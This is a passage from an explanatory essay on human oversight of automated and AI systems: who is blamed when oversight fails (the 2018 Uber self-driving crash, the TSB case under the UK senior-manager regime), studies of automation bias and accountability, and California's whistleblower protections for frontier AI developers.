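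That question may matter less than it seems, because banks need not use the framework to assess themselves, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The firm still advises them to be ready to show that their controls work, including their procedures for escalation and overrides. In April the OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, so the rules may change again.

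### Who takes the blame when oversight fails?

Pay and promotion influence what an overseer does before an accident. Afterwards, the organisation, the courts and the public decide whether she was at fault. They may make her a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure she had only limited power to prevent. Elish's examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

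Passi and Singh extend the idea to people who use AI agents, and Green's argument about shifted blame, described earlier, is similar.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the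 safety driver to act in the meantime. It had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while its software was driving.

The board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. But it also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its ineffective supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely looked at the videos of drivers that could have revealed phone use. The investigators also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

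The criminal law divided the blame differently. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family and suspended its tests for several months, but no manager faced a criminal charge.

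The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, since she had a working brake and steering wheel, and an attentive driver might well have avoided the crash. It was therefore fair to hold her responsible for using her phone. But her job did not help her stay attentive. Bainbridge had warned about the problem of uneventful displays 35 years earlier, and the second crew member had been one protection against it. The case fits the crumple zone in that investigators blamed several parties, but only the most junior one got a criminal record.

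### Naming a senior manager in advance

British financial regulation tries to keep blame from falling only on junior staff. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. It requires each firm to decide in advance which senior person is responsible for each important part of its business, and to give the regulator a written statement of these responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

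A regulator held an executive at the bank TSB personally to account for a technology failure. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank was managing its main supplier properly.

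No AI system was involved, but the point about suppliers matters for AI because most banks buy their models from other companies. US examiners take a similar view of the institution, though not of the individual. Greenberg Traurig explains that, under the OCC's framework, a bank that outsources an AI system generally remains accountable for managing the system's risks.

If a regime like this had covered Uber's tests, a named manager would have had to explain why each car carried only one person and why nobody checked the video. The main advantage is that the company would have known before the crash who that manager was. The manager would also have had a personal reason to approve the cost of a second driver.

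The regime has weaknesses. A manager can protect herself with memos and committee minutes that show she took reasonable steps but don't make anything safer. She might also require overseers to sign for every decision, which would shift the blame back to them. And the regime covers only financial firms, so a hospital or hiring company that uses AI in Britain doesn't have to name anyone under it.

### Does accountability make people check?

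Fear of blame might make overseers more careful, or it might make them accept the system's answer because disagreeing is harder to defend. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. Students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They could make errors of omission (missing a problem the aid failed to report) and errors of commission (following its advice when more reliable instruments contradicted it).

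The students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others. An employer that holds an overseer accountable for speed should not expect the same benefit.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In a related 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability from outside had no clear effect, possibly because pilots already work under strict accountability every day. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation did make fewer errors. It is unclear whether this feeling reduced errors, since careful pilots may also be more likely to feel responsible.

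Both studies are old and used simple aids. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to the reminders that employers give overseers today. Participants chose job applicants with help from an AI system. The researchers told some of them that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder about responsibility did not. This study is also dated now, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with people supervising AI agents.

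These results can be reconciled. Telling someone that she is responsible gives her nothing to do, whereas expecting to explain a decision afterwards gives her a reason to look for evidence while she is making it. A hospital could therefore ask each radiologist to explain a few randomly chosen decisions every month. The sample should include cases where she accepted the software's answer, so that she isn't discouraged from overriding it, a problem Sterz and colleagues described.

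### Protection for those who object

An employer may ignore an overseer's warning even if she has done her job properly. Some developers have internal channels for reporting this, such as Anthropic's system for anonymous reports, but an employee who takes her warning outside the company risks losing her job and perhaps valuable shares.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects some overseers who report problems. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting that the company has broken the Act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but doesn't have to be right. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate,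 and the company can't use a contract to prevent them.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who faces retaliation can sue, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report. This helps because an employer can nearly always find some other complaint about an employee.

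The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may not qualify. Contractors are also excluded, and many annotators are contractors. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that regularly gives a few people dangerous medical advice would probably fall below that threshold.

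Other California law protects employees more generally when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal. That would cover the engineer if the danger she noticed was also illegal. But a poorly overseen AI system can be dangerous without breaking any rule, and a nurse or an analyst who objects in that case may have to depend on her employer's goodwill.
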